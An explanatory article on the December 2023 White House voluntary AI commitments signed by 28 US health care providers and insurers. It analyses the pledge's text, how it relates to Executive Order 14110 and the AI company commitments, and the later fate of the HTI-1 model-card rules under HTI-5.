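# The December 2023 White House AI commitments by 28 US health care providers and payers

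## The announcement and the 28 organisations that signed

On 14 December 2023 the White House announced that 28 American hospital systems, clinics and health insurers had signed voluntary commitments on how they would buy, build and use artificial intelligence. The text they signed, *Health Sector AI Commitments* (2023), is a few pages long and consists of five one-sentence promises followed by additional details. It deals chiefly with "frontier models", the signatories' term for large machine learning models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Hospitals had used narrower predictive software for years, for example to estimate which patients might develop sepsis. General-purpose models that could draft a clinic note or summarise a medical record were new to most of them, and nobody had settled who should set the rules for their use.

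The health care pledge was modelled on promises that the White House collected in July and September 2023 from companies that develop AI. It also followed an October executive order in which President Biden gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) a list of tasks on AI.

### What the executive order asked of HHS

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. The instructions in Section 8(b), which covers health care, are all addressed to the Secretary of HHS rather than to hospitals or insurers.

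The Secretary had 90 days to set up an AI task force, which then had a year to write a strategic plan for responsible deployment. The plan had to contain policies and frameworks, "possibly including regulatory action", on subjects such as human oversight of AI output, monitoring of how tools perform in real use and across population groups, and documentation to help users judge which uses are safe in their own setting. HHS also had 180 days to develop a strategy for determining whether AI tools in health care were good enough, which meant working out how to assess them before they reached the market and oversee them afterwards.

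A separate clause gave HHS a year to establish an AI safety programme with Patient Safety Organizations, federally listed bodies to which health care providers voluntarily report errors. The programme would produce a common framework for identifying clinical errors caused by AI, and specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients or caregivers, including through bias. HHS would then analyse the data and circulate informal guidance. The order did not require hospitals to report any errors or incidents.

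The order's wording on discrimination was softer still. It gave HHS 180 days to "consider appropriate actions" to help providers that receive federal money understand and comply with nondiscrimination law where AI is involved. Its examples were technical assistance for providers and payers, and guidance in response to complaints.

The earliest of these deadlines was 28 January 2024, so HHS's strategic plan, quality strategy and safety programme were not yet due when the 28 organisations signed in mid-December 2023. HHS published the strategic plan on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Trump rescinded the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*.

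### The AI company commitments

AI companies made the promises that served as the template in two rounds. On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) set out their commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials, who were already preparing an executive order, described the promises as a bridge to government action.

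There were eight commitments, under three headings: safety, security and trust.

- **Safety.** The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and would share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers.
- **Security.** They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and would make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.
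- **Trust.** They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. They would also give priority to research on societal risks and build AI for large public problems. Cancer prevention was the first example.

The scope was narrower than these summaries suggest. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only generative models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that signed in July therefore made no commitments about the products it was already selling. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

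The White House also created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their word or for informing the public. To fill that gap, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the public documents of 16 companies (the original 15 plus Apple, which joined in July 2024) through the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence.

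### What the government announced on 14 December

Three of Biden's senior advisers signed the White House post: Lael Brainard, who advised him on the economy, Neera Tanden, on domestic policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office. They presented the pledge as building on the executive order, work at HHS and the AI companies' commitments. The signatories promised to develop AI that improves care and access, to align its outcomes with the "FAVES" principles (fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe), to tell users when they receive largely AI-generated content that no human has reviewed, to follow a risk management framework, and to proceed responsibly.

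The three officials wrote that AI tools without testing and human oversight can make clinical errors that are "costly at best—and dangerous at worst", and can produce diagnoses biased by race or gender when the training data do not represent the patients. They listed faster reading of medical images, cheaper drug development and less paperwork for clinicians as benefits, and cited an estimate that AI could save hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They thought widespread adoption across the sector was still "a long way off".

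HHS issued a fact sheet the same day, which the trade magazine Healthcare Purchasing News (2023) reprinted as *Biden Administration Announces Voluntary Commitments from Leading Healthcare Companies*. HHS considered the pledge new because earlier government efforts, including the AI company commitments, had mostly addressed the "supply-side", the developers of models, devices and record software. The 28 were on the "demand-side", which HHS described as organisations that develop, purchase and implement AI for their own use in health care.

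That distinction is useful because a hospital makes decisions that no developer can, such as which patients a tool is used on and whether a nurse reads the output before it is sent. But the two sides overlap. HHS itself counted development among the demand side's activities, and the pledge explicitly covers models that signatories build themselves. The demand side had also received federal attention before December. In the same fact sheet, HHS mentioned that it had proposed a civil rights rule covering clinical algorithms, and that Medicare Advantage insurers, the private companies that run Medicare plans, already had to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

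HHS cautioned that the commitments "are not dispositive of compliance under federal law", so an organisation could not cite its signature as proof that its use of AI was lawful.

In the fact sheet, HHS incorrectly wrote that 15 AI companies made their commitments in July 2023. Seven made them that month, and the other eight did so in September.

Sources differ slightly on where the signing took place. HealthITAnalytics' *Providers, Payers Sign Pledge for Ethical, Responsible AI in Healthcare* places it at the annual meeting of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS office that certifies health record software. Neal Khosla, the chief executive of the signatory Curai Health, posted that his company was joining the others "at the White House". Miliard's *White House gets pledges from big healthcare players on AI safety* reports that ONC had published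 its HTI-1 rule one day before the signing. The rule requires transparency about predictive algorithms in certified record software.

### Who signed

Neither the White House nor HHS labelled the 28 organisations as providers, payers or both. The table sorts them by their main business in December 2023.

| Type | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Hospital systems (17) | California: John Muir Health, Keck Medicine, UC Davis Health, UC San Diego Health. Illinois: Endeavor Health, OSF HealthCare, Rush University System for Health. Massachusetts: Boston Children's Hospital, Tufts Medicine. Pennsylvania: Main Line Health, WellSpan Health. Elsewhere: Bassett Healthcare Network (New York), Duke Health (North Carolina), Emory Healthcare (Georgia), Fairview (Minnesota), Houston Methodist (Texas), Medical University of South Carolina Health |
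| Hospital systems with their own health plan (4) | Geisinger (Pennsylvania), Health First (Florida), Mass General Brigham (Massachusetts), Sanford Health (South Dakota) |
| Hospital systems that co-own a health plan (2) | Allina Health (Minnesota, with Aetna), Hackensack Meridian (New Jersey, in Braven Health) |
| Insurers (4) | CVS Health (owner of Aetna), Devoted Health, Oscar, Premera Blue Cross |
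| Virtual care company (1) | Curai Health |

The groupings are approximate. CVS Health is partly an insurer, but it also runs pharmacies, clinics and a company that manages drug benefits. Hospital systems quite often take minority stakes in regional insurance ventures, so one or two names in the top row may belong in a lower one. Some signatories are also easily mistaken for insurers with similar names. Health First in Florida is separate from the New York insurer Healthfirst, and the hospital system Tufts Medicine is separate from the insurer Tufts Health Plan.

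Wicklund (2023), in *Biden Administration Touts Collaboration in Forming AI Governance*, described the administration as working with "some of the biggest health systems and payers". That description fits CVS Health and Mass General Brigham, but most of the other signatories are regional systems, many of them attached to universities. The insurers UnitedHealth Group, Elevance Health, Cigna, Centene and Humana did not sign. Neither did the big for-profit hospital chains HCA Healthcare, Tenet and Community Health Systems, or their large non-profit counterparts CommonSpirit Health, Ascension, Trinity Health and Providence. Kaiser Permanente, a major insurer and hospital operator, is also absent. Neither the White House nor HHS said whom they had invited, so the absent organisations may have refused, been delayed by legal review or never been invited.

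The organisations chose to sign, and academic medical centres are more likely than small rural hospitals to employ people who can evaluate a model, so the list is a poor guide to American health care in general. Brainard and colleagues hoped that more would join "in the weeks ahead", and the number of signatories had reached 37 by the end of February 2024.

### Who wrote the pledge

Published accounts disagree on who drafted the pledge. *Independence Blue Cross Latest Name Added to the White House Healthcare AI Commitments* (Lutton, 2024) says the White House did, but gives no source. *Healthcare providers to join US plan to manage AI risks*, Shalal's Reuters report from the day of the announcement, describes the companies as signing Biden's own voluntary commitments, which also suggests that the White House drafted them.

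*Healthcare Providers and AI Companies Commit to Safe AI Use*, a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, instead describes the initiative as "led and organized by the Coalition for Health AI", an industry group of health systems and technology companies that writes guidance on medical AI. This evidence is weak, because the copy of the note on the legal news site JD Supra lacks the phrase, so somebody changed the text, and both versions date the announcement a day too early. Some signatories also belonged to the coalition (Duke Health helped found it), which might explain the credit.

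The signatories gave yet another account of how the commitments were developed. Paul Uhrig, Bassett's chief legal and digital health officer, wrote on LinkedIn that "we have collaborated with these innovative providers and payers to define" them. Bill Gassen, Sanford Health's chief executive, said Sanford was honoured "to help lead this effort" and had worked with colleagues on the framework for several weeks. Wicklund quoted both men the day after the announcement. Oscar made the strongest claim about its own role. Two of its staff, Garza and Rice, wrote in *Now is the Time to Prepare Best Practices to Use AI Responsibly* (2024) that the company "co-authored" the commitments in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI's customer story *Oscar* describes Oscar as leading a coalition of 37 payers and providers "in partnership with the White House". That cannot be an exact account of the original drafting,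 because 37 was the tally in the February after the announcement.

The document names no author, but it is written in the signatories' voice throughout, including the statement that "each of us employ our own specific approach to risk management". Its file name contains the word "FINAL" and the date 9 December 2023, five days before the announcement and 40 days after the executive order. ONC's website hosts the file. Some of the wording came from the White House. The opening paragraph refers to "three principles that must be fundamental to the future of AI", a phrase that appears in both the July and the September fact sheets, and the details echo the call to AI companies to work on early cancer detection and prevention.

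So several signatories helped write the pledge, and whoever drafted it had access to the AI company commitments. It was most likely a joint draft, with a small group of signatories doing much of the work and federal officials convening them, commenting on the text, or both. This is consistent with the account by Brainard and colleagues, who wrote that the organisations had acted "in response to the Administration's leadership" and did not claim authorship. It is not known who wrote the first draft or how much officials changed it. Authorship affects how to read the pledge, because an industry that writes its own rules tends to choose ones its members already follow or can easily adopt.

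### Why organisations said they signed

Most of the stated reasons for signing come from press statements, several of which Fierce Healthcare collected. Khosla said that the health care system "desperately needs AI to expand access to high-quality care". Mario Schlosser, Oscar's co-founder and chief technology officer, called large models "a once-in-a-generation opportunity", nearly the same words as the pledge's opening sentence. Craig Albanese, chief executive of Duke University Health System, hoped that AI would free staff from administrative chores for patient care. He was also the one who dwelt on misuse, saying that by signing, Duke was "publicly stating our commitment to work toward the better good". Gassen spoke for rural patients, who make up two-thirds of Sanford's patients. None of the four named a practice that his organisation would start or stop because of the pledge.

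There was also a political reason for the commitments. Wicklund reported that many people in health care wanted the industry to police itself and still resented "meaningful use", the federal criteria that had governed the troubled introduction of electronic medical records. A public promise made with the White House supported their case for self-regulation.

Garza and Rice urged health technology companies to regulate themselves proactively and to help shape the rules while policymakers were still working them out. They thought industry-wide adoption of the commitments would set "a precedent for future federal action". In the same post they objected to state bills in New York, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania on the use of algorithms in insurers' coverage reviews and claims, because they thought the bills failed to separate high-risk uses from harmless ones. Oscar had a direct stake in the rules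 because it was already using OpenAI's models to document conversations with patients and to answer doctors' questions about claims. According to OpenAI, Oscar expected to automate the investigation of at least 4,000 claims tickets a month.

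## What the text of the pledge promises

The pledge lists five commitments, then gives additional details on each. These details contain most of what a hospital or insurer would have to do and most of the qualifications, so a commitment that looks firm in the list can be weaker in the details.

### Which models it covers

*Health Sector AI Commitments* defines frontier models by their large scale and the variety of tasks they can perform. The definition sets no threshold for size or ability, so it covered general-purpose models already on sale in December 2023. Brainard, Tanden and Prabhakar (2023) called them foundation models in *Delivering on the Promise of AI to Improve Health Outcomes*.

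A tool that only estimates the risk of sepsis falls outside that definition. But a sentence between the commitments and the details contains the phrase "predictive and other frontier model uses", which suggests that the drafters counted at least some predictive AI as frontier models. The text leaves this unclear, which matters because predictive tools were the AI that hospitals had used longest. One signatory could reasonably apply the pledge to its sepsis alert while another excluded the same product.

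### The promise to develop AI

The first commitment is to develop AI "vigorously" for both delivering and paying for care. The signatories name six aims: health equity, access, affordability, better outcomes through coordinated care, patient experience and less burnout among clinicians. The pledge elaborates on this commitment in a single sentence about a once-in-a-generation opportunity, with no budget, project or target. An organisation already building AI for any of these purposes could keep the commitment without changing anything.

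The lack of detail is most noticeable on payment, where the pledge has no provision on how an insurer may use AI to approve or refuse coverage. Healthcare Dive reported that Humana, which did not sign, faced a new lawsuit the week of the pledge over an algorithm that allegedly cut off payment for rehabilitative care too early.

### The FAVES principles

Under the second commitment, signatories will work with "peers and partners" to align outcomes with the FAVES principles, which ONC had proposed in its draft of the HTI-1 rule. The pledge defines the five terms as follows:

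- **Fair:** the model's outcomes show no prejudice or favouritism towards a person or group because of characteristics they were born with or acquired.
- **Appropriate:** the outputs of the model, and of the process around it, suit the particular setting and population.
- **Valid:** evidence from both internal and external data shows that those outputs estimate the target values accurately and as expected.
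- **Effective:** the outcomes have demonstrated benefit in real-world conditions.
- **Safe:** the outcomes carry no known unacceptable risks, and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks.

The pledge's terms are demanding if read literally. An organisation cannot demonstrate real-world benefit before it has used a model, so "effective" can only work as a test for continuing or expanding a use. "Valid" suits predictive AI much better than models that write text. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with whether the patient develops sepsis, but a drafted reply to a patient's question has no single correct answer, and the pledge contains no guidance on what to measure instead.

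The pledge does not include a measure of whether a model is "fair". A hospital might compare the model's error rates between racial groups, or compare how often it recommends a referral for each group, and a model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Because the definition of "safe" includes the word "known", an organisation can meet it more easily if it has not looked very hard for risks.

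The signatories then qualify the whole list by saying they "believe" the principles should apply, "where feasible", to outcomes of frontier models that support clinical decisions. They do not say who decides what is feasible. A model that suggests billing codes supports no clinical decision, so the principles may not cover it, although an earlier sentence in the same part refers to health care operations in general. It is also unclear whether an insurer makes a clinical decision when it judges a treatment medically unnecessary.

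### Telling users when AI wrote something

The third commitment is the one patients are most likely to notice. Signatories promise to tell users when content is largely AI-generated and no human has reviewed or edited it. The detailed wording is slightly stricter, exempting content only if a human edits or "closely" reviews it before it reaches end users.

Suppose a patient asks through a hospital's website whether to take a blood pressure tablet that she forgot in the morning. If a chatbot's answer goes straight to her, the hospital has promised to tell her that AI wrote it. The hospital does not have to tell her if a nurse first corrects the timing in the draft, or reads it closely and changes nothing. The case is harder if the nurse glances at the draft for three seconds and sends it. That is arguably a review, which would satisfy the short commitment, but it is hardly a close one, and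 the pledge has no test for distinguishing the two.

The signatories also left "users" undefined. Healthcare Dive took the word to mean patients, while VentureBeat invited its readers to "imagine clinicians and healthcare workers". When a model summarises a medical record for a doctor, nobody reviews the summary before the doctor opens it, so the hospital has to label it only if doctors count as users. The stated purpose of this part is to build "consumer and clinician trust", which supports counting both patients and clinicians.

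The promise covers content, not decisions. If an algorithm recommends ending a patient's rehabilitation and an employee writes the letter, the pledge gives the patient no right to know that AI was involved. It also doesn't specify what the notice should look like or where it should appear. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA policy database, later closed several of these gaps. It requires a notice to the patient in a set place in the message, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the text.

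### The risk management framework

The fourth commitment is the most substantive. The signatories cite federal reference material, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, as well as a framework for insurers that state insurance commissioners were still developing. They do not bind themselves to any of these, and each organisation may keep its own approach to risk as long as it covers three practices.

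A hospital might want to use one frontier model both to summarise records for emergency doctors and to draft appeals when an insurer refuses to pay.

1. **Risk analysis.** The hospital considers what could go wrong in each use, how likely that is and how bad it would be. This applies to every frontier model, whether the hospital bought it, built it or derived it from an open source model. Because the analysis depends on the use case, one model needs two analyses here. A summary that omits a drug allergy could injure someone, whereas a poor appeal letter would mostly cost time and money.
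2. **Risk mitigation.** The hospital chooses precautions to match the level of risk. The text treats testing before deployment and continued monitoring of outcomes as a given. Human review is weaker, because signatories only promise to "consider" it "as needed". The hospital might require doctors to check every summary against the record. It could also think about such a rule, decide against it, and still be keeping its promise.
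3. **Governance.** The hospital sets policies on how it acquires, manages and uses data. It keeps a list of all applications that use frontier models, and it defines who may approve them. Both jobs go on the list, and somebody with the authority to do so has to approve each one.

The list is the most concrete item in the pledge. It is hard to keep complete because a vendor can add a general-purpose model to software the hospital already owns, and a hospital that does not ask its vendors may not know.

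The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that these three practices resemble those in the final HTI-1 rule. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, the rule required developers of certified record software to publish their risk management practices at a publicly accessible link and review them every year. Their risk analysis had to cover eight characteristics of a predictive tool, including fairness, security and whether people can understand it. The signatories did not promise to publish their practices or review them annually, and they did not specify a set of characteristics for their risk analyses to cover.

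### Prototypes, open source models and training

Under the fifth commitment, to research and develop "swiftly" but responsibly, signatories will try out new uses on test data, in systems separate from live care or in internal applications, "whenever practicable". They will monitor the quality and accuracy of model outputs, for instance through their existing quality assurance programmes. They praise open source models as a source of competition and promise to mitigate the risks of using them "where appropriate". They also promise to meet their existing obligations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

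The promise on training is broader than the others. Signatories "will expect" everyone who develops or uses frontier models to take training on safe use, including how to avoid bias and keep data secure. A hospital system that gives all its doctors a note-writing tool would therefore expect all of them to take the training. This wording does not commit signatories to withholding a tool from people who have not yet taken it.

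### Which promises an outsider could check

The promises differ a good deal in how far anybody could establish whether a signatory kept them.

| Promise | Evidence that would settle it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on unreviewed AI content | The content itself, plus a record of any human review | Patients in part; fully only with internal records |
| Sharing best practices with industry and the public | Published guidance | Anyone, though a single conference talk might count |
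| List of applications that use frontier models | The list, compared with the software in use | Someone with internal access |
| Risk analysis and testing before deployment | Dated analyses and test results | Someone with internal access |
| Defined roles for approving models | The written policy | Someone with internal access |
| Training for developers and users | Attendance records | Someone with internal access |
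| "Vigorous" and "swift" but responsible development | None specified | Nobody |
| Outcomes aligned with FAVES "where feasible" | None specified; no measures or thresholds | Nobody |
| "Appropriate" mitigation, human review "as needed" | None specified | Nobody |

Even the notice is hard for outsiders to check. A patient who receives an unlabelled message cannot tell whether a nurse reviewed it or the hospital broke its promise. The exception is a chatbot that answers within a second, because no human could have read the reply first.

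Most of the checkable promises concern paperwork and procedure, and an organisation could keep all of them while using a model that works badly. The promises about results for patients matter more, but the pledge provides no way to test them. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in the AI company commitments and recommended that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that it had been met. The application list has a clear goal but does not state what evidence a signatory should produce, or for whom.

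The pledge sets no deadlines, even for drawing up the list. It does not require signatories to report to the public or the government, and it provides for no auditor, no penalties and no procedure for removing an organisation that ignores it. HHS cautioned in the fact sheet, reprinted by Healthcare Purchasing News, that signing does not settle compliance with federal law, so privacy and civil rights law applied to signatories as before.

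### The case for loose wording, and the objection

There are decent reasons to write a pledge this way. The 28 organisations included a children's hospital, several insurers and a company that sees patients only online, and a single set of detailed rules would have suited few of them. The technology was also changing quickly. Wicklund quoted Gassen of Sanford Health, who expected AI to help "likely in ways that we cannot fully anticipate today", and a precise test written in December 2023 could have been out of date within a year. Wang and colleagues, who are generally critical of voluntary measures, grant that such measures let organisations try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk.

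The signatories agreed on three headings for risk management and kept their own methods under each. The 2024 article *Practical implementation of generative artificial intelligence systems in healthcare* says the pledge would probably lay the groundwork for regulation. It also calls the pledge a "harmonised framework", which overstates how much the signatories agreed on.

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action where a company has changed nothing, and that companies may implement a promise only partly or in ways nobody can verify. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, made a related complaint about large insurers' promises to streamline prior authorization, the approval that patients need before some treatments. It argued in *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* that those promises largely repeated existing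 obligations. The HIPAA sentence in the health care AI pledge also repeats existing obligations, but the criticism is less convincing for the application list and the disclosure notice, which do more than restate privacy law.

A pledge without enforcement can still be a useful standard for judging conduct. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, a 2026 article, describes the voluntary ethical principles that companies in the field publish as self-reported and unenforceable, but also as a public benchmark. The health care pledge can serve that purpose only where its wording is definite and the evidence is available.

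The argument for flexibility justifies leaving the methods open but not the absence of reporting, because a hospital can choose its own way of managing risk and still publish a list of the AI applications it uses. As one possible measure, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment. For the 28 signatories, that would have been June 2024. A summary of the applications could leave out vendor contracts and security details, which some might have objected to revealing.

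### Comparison with the AI company commitments

The health care pledge takes the three principles of safety, security and trust almost word for word from the July AI company commitments, but does not keep their meaning. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July text, explains each principle and uses security to mean protecting models against hackers and disloyal insiders. The health care pledge uses the three words once, without defining them, and the security it covers is mostly the protection of patient data.

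The commitment to label AI content changed more. The AI companies promised watermarks or similar technical marks only for audio and images, which left out text, the bulk of what a hospital sends its patients. The health care version covers content of any kind and relies on telling the reader, but it has an exemption for human review that the companies' version lacks. Both versions mention early cancer detection, but the health care version is weaker. The companies agreed to support research on problems of that sort, whereas the health care signatories only mention the government's call for it while explaining why AI is a great opportunity.

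Several of the companies' promises have no counterpart in the pledge:

- **Model weights.** The companies undertook to guard unreleased weights. Organisations that buy access to a model usually do not hold its weights, so leaving this out was sensible for most signatories. Wang and colleagues criticise the original commitments for imposing the same duty on companies that largely do not develop models.
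- **Outside testing.** The companies agreed to have independent experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The health care signatories promised to test, without involving anyone from outside.
- **Public reporting.** The companies agreed to publish their models' limitations, safety evaluations and effects on fairness. The difference between developers and users of AI does not explain this omission. A hospital knows things that a developer cannot, such as how often its own clinicians correct a model's drafts, and it could publish them.

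The health care pledge is broader in scope than the AI companies' pledge. The companies' promises about particular models excluded those they were already selling, both in the July text and in the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). If a hospital that had signed the health care pledge used GPT-4 to draft messages in December 2023, the hospital's promises applied but OpenAI's model-specific promises did not.

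The two documents also differ in how long they last. The AI companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The White House introduced the July version as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The health care signatories set no end date and did not describe their pledge as a step towards regulation. They wrote that they intended to revise the pledge "at reasonable intervals" as they learned from using it.

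## What happened to the pledge and the federal rules around it

More organizations signed the pledge in the few months after December 2023, but there is no public information about the pledge after that. The federal rules around it changed far more. The HTI-1 rule turned the FAVES principles into disclosure requirements for software developers, and in October 2026 ONC decided to remove those requirements.

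### Later signatories and the promised revision

Nine more organisations joined in the first eleven weeks, bringing the total to 37 by 28 February 2024. Lutton reported that the latest was Independence Blue Cross, a Philadelphia insurer. Mike Vennera, one of its executives, was proud to have "a seat at the table", so influence over policy seems to have been part of the appeal. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, had already joined. Lutton did not name the other seven new members.

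Cedars-Sinai announced its signature in an undated article that was online by April 2024. The headline says "40 Health Systems" and the text says "nearly 40 health systems and insurers", which may be the same 37 rounded up. Cedars-Sinai said the commitments were consistent with the strategy its AI Council was already following and named no practice that would change. It had also recently joined the Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network, a group of health care institutions led by Microsoft, which planned to give members tools for measuring the outcomes of AI in use, which the pledge did not provide.

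A web search found no website for the initiative, no complete list of the 37 and no revised version of *Health Sector AI Commitments*, although the signatories had said they intended to revise it. This is weak evidence that no revision exists, since one could have circulated privately or been on a page that search engines missed. But anyone who wants to hold a signatory to its commitments has only the December 2023 text to use.

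### The end of the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation did not formally change the signatories' promises, because the order had never bound hospitals or insurers and the pledge did not depend on it.

The practical loss was on the government's side, where HHS no longer had a presidential instruction to develop its AI quality strategy or its safety programme with Patient Safety Organizations. The administration that had convened the signatories had also left office, and its announcement of the pledge remains on an archived copy of the Biden White House website.

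Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. The new order applied to federal rules, so it did not affect the private pledge, but it put HTI-1 at risk. ONC had proposed HTI-1's transparency requirements in April 2023, six months before Biden signed his order, but later conceded that many of the assumptions behind them matched that order's goals.

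### HTI-1 and the model card

HTI-1 gave hospitals some of the information they would need to judge a tool against FAVES, though mainly for predictive AI. ONC published the final rule in the Federal Register on 9 January 2024 (ONC, 2024). *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health record software.

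From 1 January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, with its certified software had to make 31 source attributes available to users. Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. These facts make up the model card. Developers also had to practise risk management for these tools.

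ONC set no threshold that tools had to meet. It wanted providers to judge whether a tool met FAVES, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* explains, and developers could choose the format of the card. The professional association AHIMA, in *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, likewise treats the attributes as information for a health care organisation's own FAVES evaluation. A developer could therefore comply by disclosing that it had no external validation to report, and the hospital would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

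Duke had already done much of this work when it signed the pledge. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) had described Sepsis Watch, a predictive model, in a standard form called a "Model Facts" label. ONC cited the label several times in HTI-1, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in one of Medicare's incentive programmes, and 96% of them reported having it in 2021. The rule's main limit was that it covered only tools "supplied by the developer", which generally excluded third-party tools. A hospital could expect a card for a sepsis alert from its record vendor, but generally not for a similar alert from a start-up.

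### Why ONC removed the model cards

ONC's HTI-5 proposal, published on 29 December 2025, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removed 14 and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC had proposed dropping every privacy and security criterion but kept the foundational ones. It still removed the requirements for model cards and for risk management of predictive tools. Both requirements end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic.

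The fullest account of the reasoning is in the proposal, where ASTP/ONC, as the office was then called, made four main arguments.

Developers had told the office that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to study source attributes during care. After most of a year, the office had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute. It concluded that its original assumption that hospitals would value this information when choosing tools "was incorrect".

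The office had estimated in HTI-1 that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years. But it now knew of no research showing that model cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.

The office also agreed with developers that the rule was uneven, because it bound makers of certified record software but not the many other technology companies selling similar AI. ASTP/ONC said it had tried to encourage consistent requirements across HHS, but its legal authority was too limited. Finally, it argued that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation, and that removing them would comply with Executive Order 14179.

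According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule kept the points about clinicians and burden, and added that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) predicts that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give providers more choice. HHS put the savings from all of HTI-5, not just the model cards, at $1.55 billion. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) shows that this is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity.

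The complaint about unevenness is the best of these arguments. The evidence on use and benefits is poor. Nobody had to report whether hospital staff opened the cards, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that they did not. The developers were probably best able to supply usage figures, but ONC cited none. One year is too short to disprove a forecast of savings over ten years. Much of the case also came from the regulated companies, in an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents makers of record software. When ONC released the final rule, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that a number of its recommendations had been adopted, but its statement does not mention model cards.

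### The objections

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model cards. Some commenters argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind. They said the committees that decide whether to buy a tool and the staff who later check its safety need the cards, and that nurses were never likely to look at them during a shift.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar case in a letter of 27 February 2026 for the California Department of Justice (2026). His office had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. Many hospitals reported relying on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and said vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether the change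 affected bias.

Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, which had collected more than 150 responses from its members. About 90% rated transparency as important. The coalition had tested its own model cards in 36 health systems. Bonta argued that ONC should improve the federal cards if hospitals found them hard to use. He added that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying its decision under administrative law.

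His evidence shows that hospitals want this information, but not that they used the model cards they had. The inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply any cards, and people readily say in surveys that transparency matters. Neither side produced a count of hospitals that had rejected, changed or kept a tool because of a model card, which would have done much to settle the dispute.

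### Testing a purchased tool without a model card

HTI-5 does not change the signatories' promises about frontier models, but it makes it harder to apply the same standard to predictive tools from electronic health record vendors. The table compares what a model card offered on each FAVES principle with what a hospital can find out on its own.

| Principle | What the model card offered | What the hospital can find out alone |
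|---|---|---|
| Fair | The data the tool learned from and how the developer validated it | Error rates by group among its own patients, if it has enough of them |
| Appropriate | The intended use and patient population | Very little, because only the developer knows what it designed the tool for |
| Valid | The developer's validation results | Accuracy on the hospital's own past records |
| Effective | Not much, since benefit depends on local use | Whether care improved after the tool went live |
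| Safe | Known risks and limits | Errors that staff notice and record |

Local testing cannot replace all of the information in a model card. Bonta's letter cites a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for intensive care management. The algorithm used past health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A hospital that compared the scores with its own spending data might have found them accurate. To see the problem, it would have needed to know that the tool predicted costs, a basic fact that a good model card includes.

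Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every update. DIHI's original label could serve as a template, because its licence allows anyone to adapt it. HTI-5 does not stop developers from still supplying cards, and a large system like Mass General Brigham can probably insist on them. A small rural hospital has less leverage and may have nobody on staff who knows what to ask for.

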